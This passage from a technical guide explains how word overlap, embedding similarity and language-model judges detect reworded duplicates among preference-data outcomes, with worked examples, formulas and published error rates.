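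None of this helps a developer who wants to make the broad claim, for example about a model's attitude to other people's welfare. The training outcomes are only a sample of what that claim covers, and a random split of pairs tests the model on the same sample it learned from.

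## How word overlap, embedding similarity and model judges compare two pairs

Grouping outcomes before a split requires telling when two sentences describe the same outcome. Developers have the same problem when they search training data for copies of benchmark questions, and they mostly use three methods. Word overlap counts the words or phrases that two texts share. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the texts. A model judge is a language model that is given both texts and asked whether they match.

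Three sentences show how the methods differ:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation |
| Reworded duplicate | America's central bank lifts borrowing costs by 2% to curb price rises |
| Near miss | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 20% to combat inflation |

The original is one of 20 example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list, and the other two are invented variants. A useful method would match the original to the reworded duplicate but not to the near miss, because someone who favours a 2% rise may well oppose a 20% one.

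### Word overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The original has 11 words, so it contains nine 3-grams, from "The Federal Reserve" to "to combat inflation". A program compares two texts by listing the n-grams in each and finding those that occur in both.

The simplest rules check for one long run of shared text. OpenAI counted a run of 13 shared words as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 shared characters for GPT-4, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

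Other rules measure how much of the test text matches a training text. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, counts a token of the test text as matched if it is part of an 8-gram that also occurs in the training text. The rule flags the test text if more than 50% of its tokens match the same training text. *Optimsyn* (2026) applies a similar rule with 5-grams and a threshold of 30%. Both rules count tokens, but the example here uses words.

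*Jaccard similarity* treats the two texts symmetrically. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams they contain between them. In single words, the original and the near miss share 10 out of 12, which gives 0.83. The original and the reworded duplicate share only "by", "2%" and "to" out of 20, which gives 0.15. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) required a Jaccard similarity of 0.95 to call two training samples duplicates, but lowered the threshold to 0.80 when either sample came from a test, so as to catch more leaks.

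These are the scores of both variants against the original:

| Measure | Reworded duplicate | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, single words | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Jaccard similarity, 3-grams | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity, 5-grams | 0 | 0.27 |
| Share of the original's words in a shared 5-gram | 0 | 0.64 |
| Share of the original's words in a shared 8-gram | 0 | 0 |
| Longest shared run of characters | 12 | 46 |

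The near miss scores at least as high as the reworded duplicate in every row, so no threshold on any of these measures can flag the duplicate without also flagging the near miss. *Optimsyn*'s rule would flag only the near miss, and the rules for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Tulu 3 would flag neither.

The near miss is not flagged by the 8-gram rule only because its number is the eighth of 11 words, which puts it in all four of the sentence's 8-grams. Another outcome on the list is "A US federal government shutdown occurs due to budget disagreements". Changing its first word to "No" reverses the meaning but leaves two of its three 8-grams intact. These cover nine of the ten words, and the rule flags the sentence as a copy.

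In mathematics, catching texts that differ only in a number can be useful, because a model can learn the method from one problem and apply it to the other. The developers of Tulu 3 were pleased that n-gram matching found such problems, since they considered the difference trivial. Yang and colleagues found a similar pair in a set of school mathematics problems and left open whether it should count as contamination. In a preference question, however, the number may decide which option should win.

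#### Giving common phrases less weight

Plain n-gram counts treat "You receive" as being as informative as "a kayak", although seven of the 20 example outcomes begin with "You receive". *Decon*, the tool that *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces for removing test questions from training data, corrects for this by weighting each n-gram by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is higher for n-grams that occur in fewer test items. The overlap is

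O = Σ idf(x) over the shared n-grams / Σ idf(y) over all n-grams of the test item.

The test item "You receive a kayak" shares two of its three 2-grams with the training text "You receive a horse", an overlap of 0.67 without weights. Among the 20 examples, "you receive" occurs in seven outcomes, "receive a" in four and "a kayak" in one. With the common definition of idf as log(20 / number of outcomes containing the 2-gram), the weights are 1.05, 1.61 and 3.00, and the overlap falls to 0.47. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-centred models, says that *Decon* reports a match at 0.8 by default.

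Weighting helps with the horse example but not with a rewording such as "Someone gives you a kayak", which shares only one 2-gram with the original outcome.

*Decon* is built for training sets with billions of documents. To save time, it samples n-grams at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in an index of all test items. When one matches, the program moves left and right through the document to collect further matches, dropping a test item once 11 n-grams have failed to match it. It computes the overlap only after this search.

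Checking only a sample of n-grams can miss short items entirely. A text of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − n + 1 n-grams, so a program that checks every m-th n-gram is certain to hit a complete copy only if m ≤ ℓ − n + 1. The Jais 3 developers calculated that checking every tenth 8-gram, the tool's default interval, could miss 7.61% of their test entries. They checked every third one instead, which left no entries at risk. The 11-word original contains four 8-grams, so the interval could be at most four. Skipping n-grams is unnecessary when a program compares only a few hundred outcomes.

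#### MinHash

Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair is impractical for billions of documents. *MinHash* estimates it from short summaries. A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each n-gram in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minima agree exactly when that n-gram occurs in both texts. The probability of agreement is therefore the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each text a list of minima, called its signature.

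A second step, *locality-sensitive hashing*, finds texts with similar signatures without comparing them all. To remove near-duplicates from web pages, the developers of *Olmo 3* divided each signature into 26 bands of 11 numbers and compared two pages further only if all 11 numbers in some band agreed. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶,

which is about 90% for J = 0.8 and 1% for J = 0.5. They then computed exact similarities for the candidates. The Beam developers used the same two steps and warn that some pairs above the threshold can slip through. With 373 outcomes there is no need to take that risk, because a laptop can compute all the exact similarities in seconds.

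### Short outcomes and long question stems

The Tulu 3 rule relies on matching 8-grams, so when applied to the outcome alone, it cannot detect a repeated outcome of fewer than eight words. For example, it would miss "You receive a kayak" even if it appeared word for word in a test. Seven of the 20 example outcomes have fewer than eight words, and 18 have fewer than 13.

Shorter n-grams can find the exact copy, but they can easily score a different item above a reworded one. Compared by single words, "You receive a kayak" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 with "You receive a horse" but 0.50 with its paraphrase, "Someone gives you a kayak".

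Some tools require stronger evidence of a match when texts are short. *Decon* scales down the scores of short texts unless the match is perfect. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, automatically accepted a token-level match between two formal statements only if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, it required an exact match of the whole problem and at least 12 content tokens. These rules were meant to guard against short or generic statements matching by chance.

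A minimum match length makes little sense for outcomes. A model that has learned a score for "You receive a kayak" can use it even if two people wrote the sentence independently. A developer should therefore check for exact matches between whole outcomes of any length, after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and number format (for example, "$500,000" and "$500000").

*Hubble* (2025), a study of what language models memorize, also treats very short test items separately. Its developers looked for verbatim copies and dropped the test items that had one, because deleting every matching training document could have removed too much data. With preferences, too, dropping test questions loses less data than dropping training questions. In the dataset of Mazeika and colleagues, an outcome appears on average in only a quarter as many test questions as training questions.

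Comparing whole questions creates the opposite problem, because they all share a long introduction. Mazeika and colleagues begin every question with the same 21 words, a sentence introducing the two options followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

This stem contains nine 13-grams and far more than 50 characters, so the rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4 would match every test question to every training question.

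The Tulu 3 rule does hardly better. Suppose a test question offers the kayak or $10, and a training question offers a sports record or an asteroid impact. The test prompt has 39 words. The first 23, which are the stem and the words "Option A", also open the training prompt, so all 23 are in shared 8-grams. They make up 59% of the test prompt, which is enough for a match. Any test question whose two outcomes total fewer than 14 words would match every training question.

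Standard answer options cause similar errors. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that n-gram matching wrongly flags as the same because both end with the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". *Olmo 3* made its matching more precise by comparing the full text of the answers and not only the letters. In a forced-choice test, where the answer is always "A" or "B", matching letters would not be evidence that two items are the same.

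The obvious remedy is to delete the fixed text first. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training dataset built from openly licensed text, filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate before it forms 13-grams. Two of its other steps would be harmful here:

- It removes common English words. Lists of such words often include "not" and "you", which can determine what an outcome means and whom it affects.
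- It subtracts all 13-grams in a benchmark's own training questions from those in the test questions. That makes sense when the developer wants to search a separate web corpus for the test. If the preference pairs used for training are themselves the benchmark's training questions, the subtraction erases the overlap that the developer is looking for.

Comparing only the outcomes leaves out the stem, the option labels and the answer letters. It also takes fewer comparisons, with 69,378 needed to compare the 373 outcomes with one another, against 26 million to compare each of the 10,196 training questions with each of the 2,550 test questions.

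### Embedding similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training teaches it to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²).

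For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they point in the same direction and length doesn't affect the cosine.

The Federal Reserve sentence and its reworded duplicate can have a high cosine similarity even though they share only three words. But the near miss may also have a high cosine similarity to the original, because it has the same topic and almost the same words. Cosine similarity is a single number, so it does not show whether two texts differ only in style or by a factor of ten.

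*Tulu 3* tried embeddings but went back to n-grams because it was hard to distinguish paraphrases from different texts of the same kind. Lists of outcomes probably make this harder, because they contain many sentences of the same kind, such as ones about gifts to the reader or hours spent on a task.

To search for duplicates, a program computes one vector per outcome and finds each outcome's *nearest neighbours*, the outcomes whose vectors have the highest cosines with its own. If it first scales all the vectors to length 1, it can compute every cosine with a single matrix multiplication. The computing time is negligible for 373 sentences, while Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of training text.

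#### Choosing a threshold

Published thresholds vary widely:

| Source | Texts | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | exam questions | 0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | code, general embedding model | 0.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | code, embeddings from a code model | 0.9 |
| *Optimsyn* | medical and general questions | 0.85 |

Embedding models spread their vectors differently, so a cosine of 0.8 can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. A single threshold can also fail within one dataset. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between exam questions on the same subject. With a threshold of 0.8, they could identify duplicates in abstract algebra but had difficulty doing so in sociology. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra.

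Preference data may well behave the same way, and cash gifts may need a different threshold from government policies. A developer could set a threshold for each kind of outcome, using pairs that a person has labelled, or skip thresholds and pass each outcome's nearest neighbours to a person or a model judge.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cybersecurity model, counts pairs with cosines between 0.75 and 0.95 as possible paraphrases. It excludes higher values on the grounds that exact matching had already caught those duplicates. With short outcomes, this upper limit could let reworded copies through. For example, exact matching would not catch "You get a kayak" and "You receive a kayak", and the upper limit would exclude them if their cosine exceeded 0.95.

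The choice of embedding model also matters for translations. Mazeika and colleagues asked some of their questions in seven languages to see whether a model's preferences stayed the same. A French test on outcomes that the model learned in English would share few or no words with its training data. Yang and colleagues note that only embedding models trained on several languages can detect such a match.

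### Model judges

A model judge can use distinctions that neither word counts nor a single cosine can express, but running it on every pair of texts in a large dataset would be too expensive. Yang and colleagues therefore first use an embedding search to retrieve the k training items most similar to each test item. They then use a fixed prompt to have a strong language model, in their case GPT-4, label each retrieved item "True" if it is a rephrased version of the test item and "False" if not. Every "True" counts as contamination.

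The model judge can't identify a duplicate that the first stage fails to retrieve. Yang and colleagues retrieved only the closest text (k = 1) when they searched several training sets, so they would miss a duplicate if even one other text ranked above it. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate in first place for only 28.4% of the problems in a set of programming-contest questions, but in the top 100 for 75.9%. For preferences, the top results could be near misses. For example, the closest neighbours of "You receive $10" might all be about other sums of money, with "Someone hands you ten dollars" further down.

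A dataset of 373 outcomes needs no retrieval stage, because a judge can compare all 69,378 pairs. At about 300 tokens per comparison, this takes about 21 million tokens. Judging all 26 million combinations of training and test questions would take 7.8 billion.

#### What counts as a duplicate

The judge also needs a definition of a duplicate. Yang and colleagues ask whether one text rephrases the other, so the order of the two texts doesn't matter. Order does matter under the functional definition of Spiesberger and colleagues, which counts an item as a duplicate if it teaches the answer. A general programming problem can teach the solution to a special case, but the special case may not teach the general solution. A judge using this definition would have to compare each pair of outcomes in both directions, which makes 138,756 comparisons in total.

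The functional definition has a more serious problem with preferences. Whether training on one outcome helps answer a question about another depends on what the first outcome was compared with and which of the two was preferred. Suppose a training pair ranks $500,000 above a horse. Anyone who prefers more money to less can infer that $600,000 is also better than a horse. If the pair had ranked the horse above $500,000, then $600,000 could be either better or worse than the horse. A judge given only the two sums cannot distinguish these cases.

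It is therefore more practical to ask the judge only whether two outcomes mean the same thing, and to have it label close relatives separately. The developer can then apply the functional definition to the much smaller number of question pairs that contain close relatives, showing the judge both pairs with their labels.

#### Instructions for the judge

Spiesberger and colleagues had their judge return three things for each pair: a yes-or-no answer, a type of relationship and an explanation. Types are useful because researchers disagree about which kinds of overlap matter, and a developer who changes the definition later can reuse the old judgements. For preferences, a short list of labels could look like this:

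| Outcome | Compared with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You receive $10 | Someone hands you ten dollars | same |
| You receive $10 | You receive $500,000 | different amount |
| A US federal government shutdown occurs due to budget disagreements | Budget talks succeed and the US government stays open | opposite |
| You receive a horse | Your neighbour receives a horse | different person affected |
| You receive a kayak | You receive a boat of any kind | broader |

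The judge's instructions should require converting units before comparing amounts, so that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". They should also specify how to read ambiguous amounts. If interest rates are at 5%, a rise "by 2%" could literally mean an increase to 5.1%, but most readers would take it to mean two percentage points, an increase to 7%. Without instructions on this, a judge might treat "by 2%" and "by two percentage points" as the same in one comparison and different in the next.

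An outcome and its opposite should have their own label, "negation", because they are not duplicates but one can still reveal the answer to a question about the other. A model that has learned to prefer "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" to some neutral event should presumably prefer the neutral event to a 10% rise in poverty. If the model has only learned to favour sentences about global poverty rates, it will wrongly prefer the rise.

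Changing who receives a benefit can completely change a preference, especially when the edit is meant to make the model less selfish. The prompt also has to specify who "you" is, because "The AI receives a horse" means the same as "You receive a horse" only if "you" refers to the model.

Spiesberger and colleagues reduced false matches by sending every pair the first judge had flagged to a stronger model, which checked whether the training item supplied the method needed for the test problem. This second pass can only remove pairs from the list. To find missed duplicates, a developer would also have to recheck some of the rejected pairs, starting with those that have high cosine similarity or carry one of the other labels in the table.

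### From matched outcomes to matched pairs

All three methods give a similarity s between two outcomes, but a preference question contains two outcomes in an arbitrary order. Suppose the test pair is (a, b) and the training pair is (c, d). A score that ignores the order is

S = max( min[s(a, c), s(b, d)], min[s(a, d), s(b, c)] ).

The first minimum compares the outcomes in the order given, and the second compares them with one pair's order swapped. Each takes the lower of two similarities, because a repeated pair must repeat both outcomes. An average would give 0.5 to two questions that share one outcome exactly and have nothing else in common. The maximum then takes the higher of the two minimums.

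For example, take these two questions:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Test | You receive a kayak | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation |
| Training | America's central bank lifts borrowing costs by 2% to curb price rises | Someone gives you a kayak |

If s is the Jaccard similarity of single words, both similarities are 0 in the order given. Swapping gives 0.50 for the kayak sentences and 0.15 for the interest-rate sentences, so S = 0.15. The formula picks the right arrangement, but the word overlap is too low to show that the pairs are the same. A judge that scores "same" as 1 and everything else as 0 would give both swapped matches a 1, so S would be 1.

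When two pairs score higher with the options swapped, the developer has to reverse the training label before comparing it with the test label. Suppose five of the six simulated citizens preferred the central bank's decision, which was the first option in the training question, so p = 5/6. The test question lists the kayak first, so the equivalent target is 1 − p, or 1/6.

The training pair leaks the answer if its reversed label agrees with the test label; otherwise, training on it teaches the wrong answer and can lower the score. The labels could disagree in Mazeika and colleagues' data because they drew a new set of citizens for each question, so two wordings of a close contest could easily get opposite majorities.

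S detects only repeated pairs. It can be 0 for two questions that share an outcome, which is item leakage. The largest of the four similarities s(a, c), s(a, d), s(b, c) and s(b, d) detects these cases, but it cannot show that a test pair is both-seen if its two outcomes come from different training pairs.

Once the developer has sorted the outcomes into groups, they can answer all these questions with a lookup. Each outcome gets its group's number, so each pair of outcomes becomes an unordered pair of numbers, such as {12, 87}. A test question repeats a training pair if its two numbers occur together in training. Otherwise, it is both-seen, one-seen or neither-seen, depending on how many of its numbers occur anywhere in training. If both options have the same group number, the question offers no real choice, and the developer should drop it.

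## How well the three methods find reworded items in labelled tests

Sorting outcomes into groups works only if the detection method assigns them correctly. Researchers measure a method's error rate by running it on pairs of texts with known labels. The results depend heavily on which pairs they choose. Embedding similarity, for example, can score above 0.98 when the non-duplicates are random texts, but do no better than guessing when they closely resemble duplicates.

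### A head-to-head test from 2023

Yang and colleagues compared all three methods on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used three subjects and built sets of 200 question pairs for each. In 100 pairs, one question was a rewording of the other. The other 100 paired questions at random. A language model wrote the rewordings, in English for one version of the test and in Chinese for another. The word-overlap rule looked for ten shared words in a row, the two embedding models used a cosine threshold of 0.5, and GPT-4 was the judge. These are the F1 scores:

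| Method | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shared words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Model judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

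Half the pairs are duplicates, so a method that flags everything would score 0.67.

The judge flagged none of the random pairs, so its lowest score, 0.94, means it found about 89 of the 100 rewordings, and its highest, 0.99, means it found about 98. On English algebra and sociology, a much smaller embedding model did slightly better than GPT-4.

On US history questions, however, the English embedding model found roughly 70 of the 100 English rewordings, while the multilingual model found about six. Yet the multilingual model found nearly all the Chinese translations of the same questions. Yang and colleagues report this failure without explaining it. A developer who relies on one embedding model could similarly miss reworded items about one kind of outcome without knowing it.

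The zeros for word overlap are not very informative, because Yang and colleagues had the language model redo each rewording until a detector such as n-gram overlap no longer flagged it. The ten-word rule therefore had little chance of finding any. Its scores on exact copies, 1 in sociology but only 0.816 in US history, are more informative. If it found all 100 copies in US history, it must also have flagged about 45 of the 100 random pairs, perhaps because history questions often share a source passage.

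No single cosine threshold suited every subject, because distinct questions resemble one another more in some subjects than in others. Two algebra questions about different theorems, for example, share a small vocabulary of groups, rings and fields. A threshold has to be above the cosines of distinct questions and below those of true rewordings, and both sets of cosines appear to be lower in sociology.

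### Near misses are much harder to reject

The main weakness of the 2023 test is its random pairs, which are easy to reject because two random algebra questions are usually about different things. A random pair of outcomes, such as a kayak and a rise in interest rates, would be just as easy. But preference datasets also contain many pairs like "You receive $10" and "You receive $10,000", and the 2023 scores don't measure how well the methods handle those.

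Researchers also call near misses *hard negatives*. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a large set of them by swapping words within sentences. One example pairs flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. People found these pairs easy, and individual labellers agreed with the majority of five at least 92% of the time.

After training on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, BERT, a leading language model of the time, classified more than 90% of such pairs correctly but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from the same source. About 31% of those PAWS pairs were true paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a program that answers "paraphrase" every time. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85%. Preference data can also contain pairs that use almost the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Your neighbour gives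 you a horse" and "You give your neighbour a horse".

Newer embedding models still have this weakness. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested nine configurations of seven models on 80 pairs of short texts. Some pairs had the same meaning and others had opposite meanings, and half of each kind had similar wording.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change nearly all the words when they restate it. In Frias's texts, reversals written this way had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful restatements averaged 0.06. The interest-rate sentences in the previous section show the same pattern. When Frias compared only these reversals and restatements, the AUC for telling them apart was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons and at most 0.04 in the rest. An AUC of 0 means that every reversal had a higher cosine than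 every restatement, so a developer lowering the threshold would flag all the reversals before the first restatement.

Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally similar wording, the two best models reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. But differences in wording usually affect the cosine more than differences in meaning do, and a threshold on the cosine can't separate the two effects. For a given model, the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording.

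Frias also tried five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on duplicates and the accuracy on non-duplicates, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model, threshold and task scored above 0.700.

Frias audited a working system that flagged rewritten instructions as changed in meaning when their cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 such changes, because all had cosines above 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine at 0.96. Altered quantities were among the worst cases.

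The tests had only ten pairs per task for each combination of meaning and wording. One annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts. The exact figures could change a lot with other data, although the direction of the results agrees with PAWS.

### Outcomes that differ only in an amount

Many preference outcomes differ only in a sum of money or a number of lives. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether embeddings preserve such numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that were identical except for a number. For example, one question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two answers say that an investor owns 20% or 5%. An embedding model is right if the question's vector has a higher cosine with the correct answer's vector than with the wrong answer's.

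Across 13 models and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for numbers such as 0.8, and was exactly 0.5 for four-digit whole numbers. It was also low for numbers that contain commas, such as "3,035", which is how people usually write larger sums of money. Embedding models built from large language models averaged 0.56, and older types averaged 0.51. Writing the numbers as words helped most models only slightly.

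This task is harder than duplicate detection in one respect: a model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, while a duplicate detector only has to detect that the two numbers differ. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to what a developer needs. They took a sentence about a shareholding, filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and computed the cosine between each sentence and the next. Nearly all the cosines were close to 1. The cosines were less concentrated near 1 when the researchers embedded the numbers without the sentence, so the shared words seem to take up most of what the vector can represent.

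The experiment compared neighbouring numbers, so $10 and $10,000 might score as less similar, but a developer can't rely on that. A threshold low enough to match "You receive $10" with "Someone hands you ten dollars" may well match it with every other cash gift in the dataset. It may also match an outcome that saves 100 dogs with one that saves 120.

A simple rule can fill this gap. The developer extracts the amounts from both outcomes, converts them to the same unit and does not label the outcomes as duplicates if the amounts differ. The embedding then only has to compare the rest of the text. The rule also has to handle amounts written as words, such as "half" or "a dozen", and outcomes that mention more than one number.

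### How model judges handle similar texts

A model judge can read the amounts in two outcomes, but its answers depend on the prompt. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tried several prompts on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and compared the model with a classifier trained on PAWS. Three of their datasets matter most here. PAWS-X contains PAWS pairs in seven languages, the second contains pairs that people had rated as similar but clearly not equivalent, and the third contains only true paraphrases.

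| Method | Wrong answers on PAWS-X | Similar pairs wrongly accepted | True paraphrases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, asked about "paraphrases" | 44.7% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7% | 2.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | 38.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% |
| The same prompt with worked examples | 33.2% | 2.4% | 50.9% |
| Classifier trained on PAWS | 15.2% | 46.6% | 31.4% |

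About 44% of the PAWS-X pairs are paraphrases, so a judge that always answered "no" would be wrong about 44% of the time. Llama 3 did no better with the first prompt. Stricter wording reduced its errors on PAWS-X and its false matches between similar sentences, but made the model miss far more true paraphrases. A developer who tunes a prompt only on similar sentences with different meanings could end up with a judge that misses half the duplicates.

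The trained classifier, by contrast, was by far the best on PAWS-X but accepted almost half of the merely similar pairs as paraphrases. It had learned to handle one kind of hard negative but had learned little about paraphrases in general.

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so a judge that a developer would use today would probably have much lower error rates. Its judgements would still depend on whether the definition is strict or lenient, as human judgements do. Two annotators who labelled 338 very similar pairs for Michail and colleagues disagreed on 56 of them.

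Recent models can still miss rare cases in a related task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines sentence pairs that test grammar, in which only one sentence should be acceptable. In a sample of 348 English pairs, native speakers did not support the intended answer for 19, or 5.5%. A panel of language models agreed with the benchmark most of the time and flagged only 1.7% of the pairs.

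Models that rated each sentence separately caught more faulty pairs but also flagged many good ones. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an F1 of 0.254. Judging grammar differs from judging whether two outcomes mean the same thing, but reworded duplicates are also rare, so a developer should measure a judge's recall on known duplicates rather than rely on its overall agreement with people.

### Duplicates from real training data

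Yang and colleagues generated their rewordings for the test. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, for existing duplicates of benchmark problems. They then checked how many of these duplicates the published filters would remove. CodeForces consists of programming-contest problems, and MBPP consists of short Python exercises.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
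|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule, 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule, 13 shared words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5%, partly because the Olmo developers had already filtered their data. That earlier filtering had probably removed many of the easiest matches.

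The functional definition of a duplicate also makes the filters look worse than they would on reworded outcomes. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP ones, the two problems have different statements and share only the algorithm that solves them. Word overlap can't be expected to find these pairs. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language make up 10% of the CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP ones.

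The filters also did badly on paraphrases. Together, they removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. Even if everything they removed had been a paraphrase, they would have caught only about 3% of the paraphrases.

#### What the cosine reveals about real duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also plotted the share of candidate pairs that were duplicates at each level of cosine similarity, using a model judge's labels for about 128,000 pairs. Below a cosine of 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8, so a high cosine is useful evidence that a pair is a duplicate but does not prove it.

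Some developers use 0.8 as a cut-off for further checks. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a set of compact language models, reports sending only pairs above that value to a model judge and then to a person. This saves work but leaves any duplicates below 0.8 unchecked. With the embedding model that Spiesberger and colleagues used, the duplicate rate rose fastest at around 0.5 to 0.6.

The plot can't show how many duplicates an embedding search misses. The judge checked only candidates from the top 0.1% of cosine similarities for each test problem, so the count excludes duplicates with lower similarity. There are so many distant pairs that even a very low duplicate rate among them can add up to many missed duplicates. For example, if 70% of 1,000 close pairs and 0.1% of a million distant pairs are duplicates, the search finds 700 duplicates and misses 1,000.

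To measure the recall of an embedding search, a developer has to identify duplicates without using that search. The developer can write rewordings of known outcomes, add them to the data and count how many the search returns. With a few hundred outcomes, the developer can also have a judge compare every pair, then check which of the duplicates it finds have low cosine similarity.

#### Checking the judge by hand

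Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against a sample of 190 items they labelled themselves. The table shows how often the judge counted each kind of pair as a duplicate. Under their definition, only the pairs in the first two rows are duplicates.

| Training problem compared with test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
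| Broader task that includes the test task | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Covers only part of the test task | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge missed 30.4% of the broader CodeForces problems and 16.5% of the broader MBPP problems, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5.5%. It did best on problems that were simply reworded, which are the closest to reworded outcomes. A developer who asks only whether two outcomes mean the same thing can therefore hope for recall well above the judge's 83.5% on the broader MBPP problems.

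These percentages come from only about 20 examples of each kind, so a recall of 83.5% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The judge labelled every example ten times, but repeated answers about the same problem add little evidence about new problems. The sample also contains programming problems, which are longer and more technical than outcomes, and none of them tests for confusion between $10 and $10,000.

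### Why rare duplicates lower precision

Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false matches when duplicates are rare. Let r be its recall, f its false-alarm rate (the share of non-duplicates that it flags) and π the share of candidate pairs that are duplicates. Its precision is

precision = r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π)).

Take the 83.5% recall and 5.5% false-alarm rate from the MBPP column, and give the judge 1,000 candidate pairs:

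| Share of duplicates | Duplicates found | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 334 of 400 | 33 of 600 | 91% |
| 10% | about 84 of 100 | about 50 of 900 | 63% |
| 1% | about 8 of 10 | about 54 of 990 | 13% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Spiesberger and colleagues took their MBPP candidates from the top 0.1% of similarities, and about 40% of them were duplicates, so most of the judge's matches there should be right. A developer who gives the same judge a less selective list gets mostly false matches.

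The same calculation applies to published precision figures. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate their judge on MBPP, and it reached 97.7% precision on a set in which 25% of pairs were duplicates. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 56% if only 1% were duplicates. Both figures measure agreement with the judge's labels, which may contain mistakes.

Comparing every pair of items in preference data lets the judge check duplicates that an embedding search would miss, but very few of those pairs are duplicates. If 50 of the 69,378 pairs among Mazeika and colleagues' 373 outcomes were duplicates, a judge with a 5.5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,800 of the others.

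That is probably too pessimistic, because most pairs of outcomes have nothing in common. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 flagged none of 300 random pairs across the three subjects. That result is still compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 1%, which would give nearly 700 false matches. A person could read that many pairs of short sentences in a day.

A second judge can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it raises the 13% precision in the last row to about 70%, but only about 70% of the duplicates pass both checks. In practice the gain in precision would probably be smaller, because two language models are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous outcomes.

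### Building a test from preference outcomes

A developer can measure these error rates directly by making a labelled set from the outcomes in the dataset. The set needs true rewordings, random pairs and several kinds of near miss, with a separate score for each kind. A single F1 score for the whole set would depend on how many easy pairs it included.

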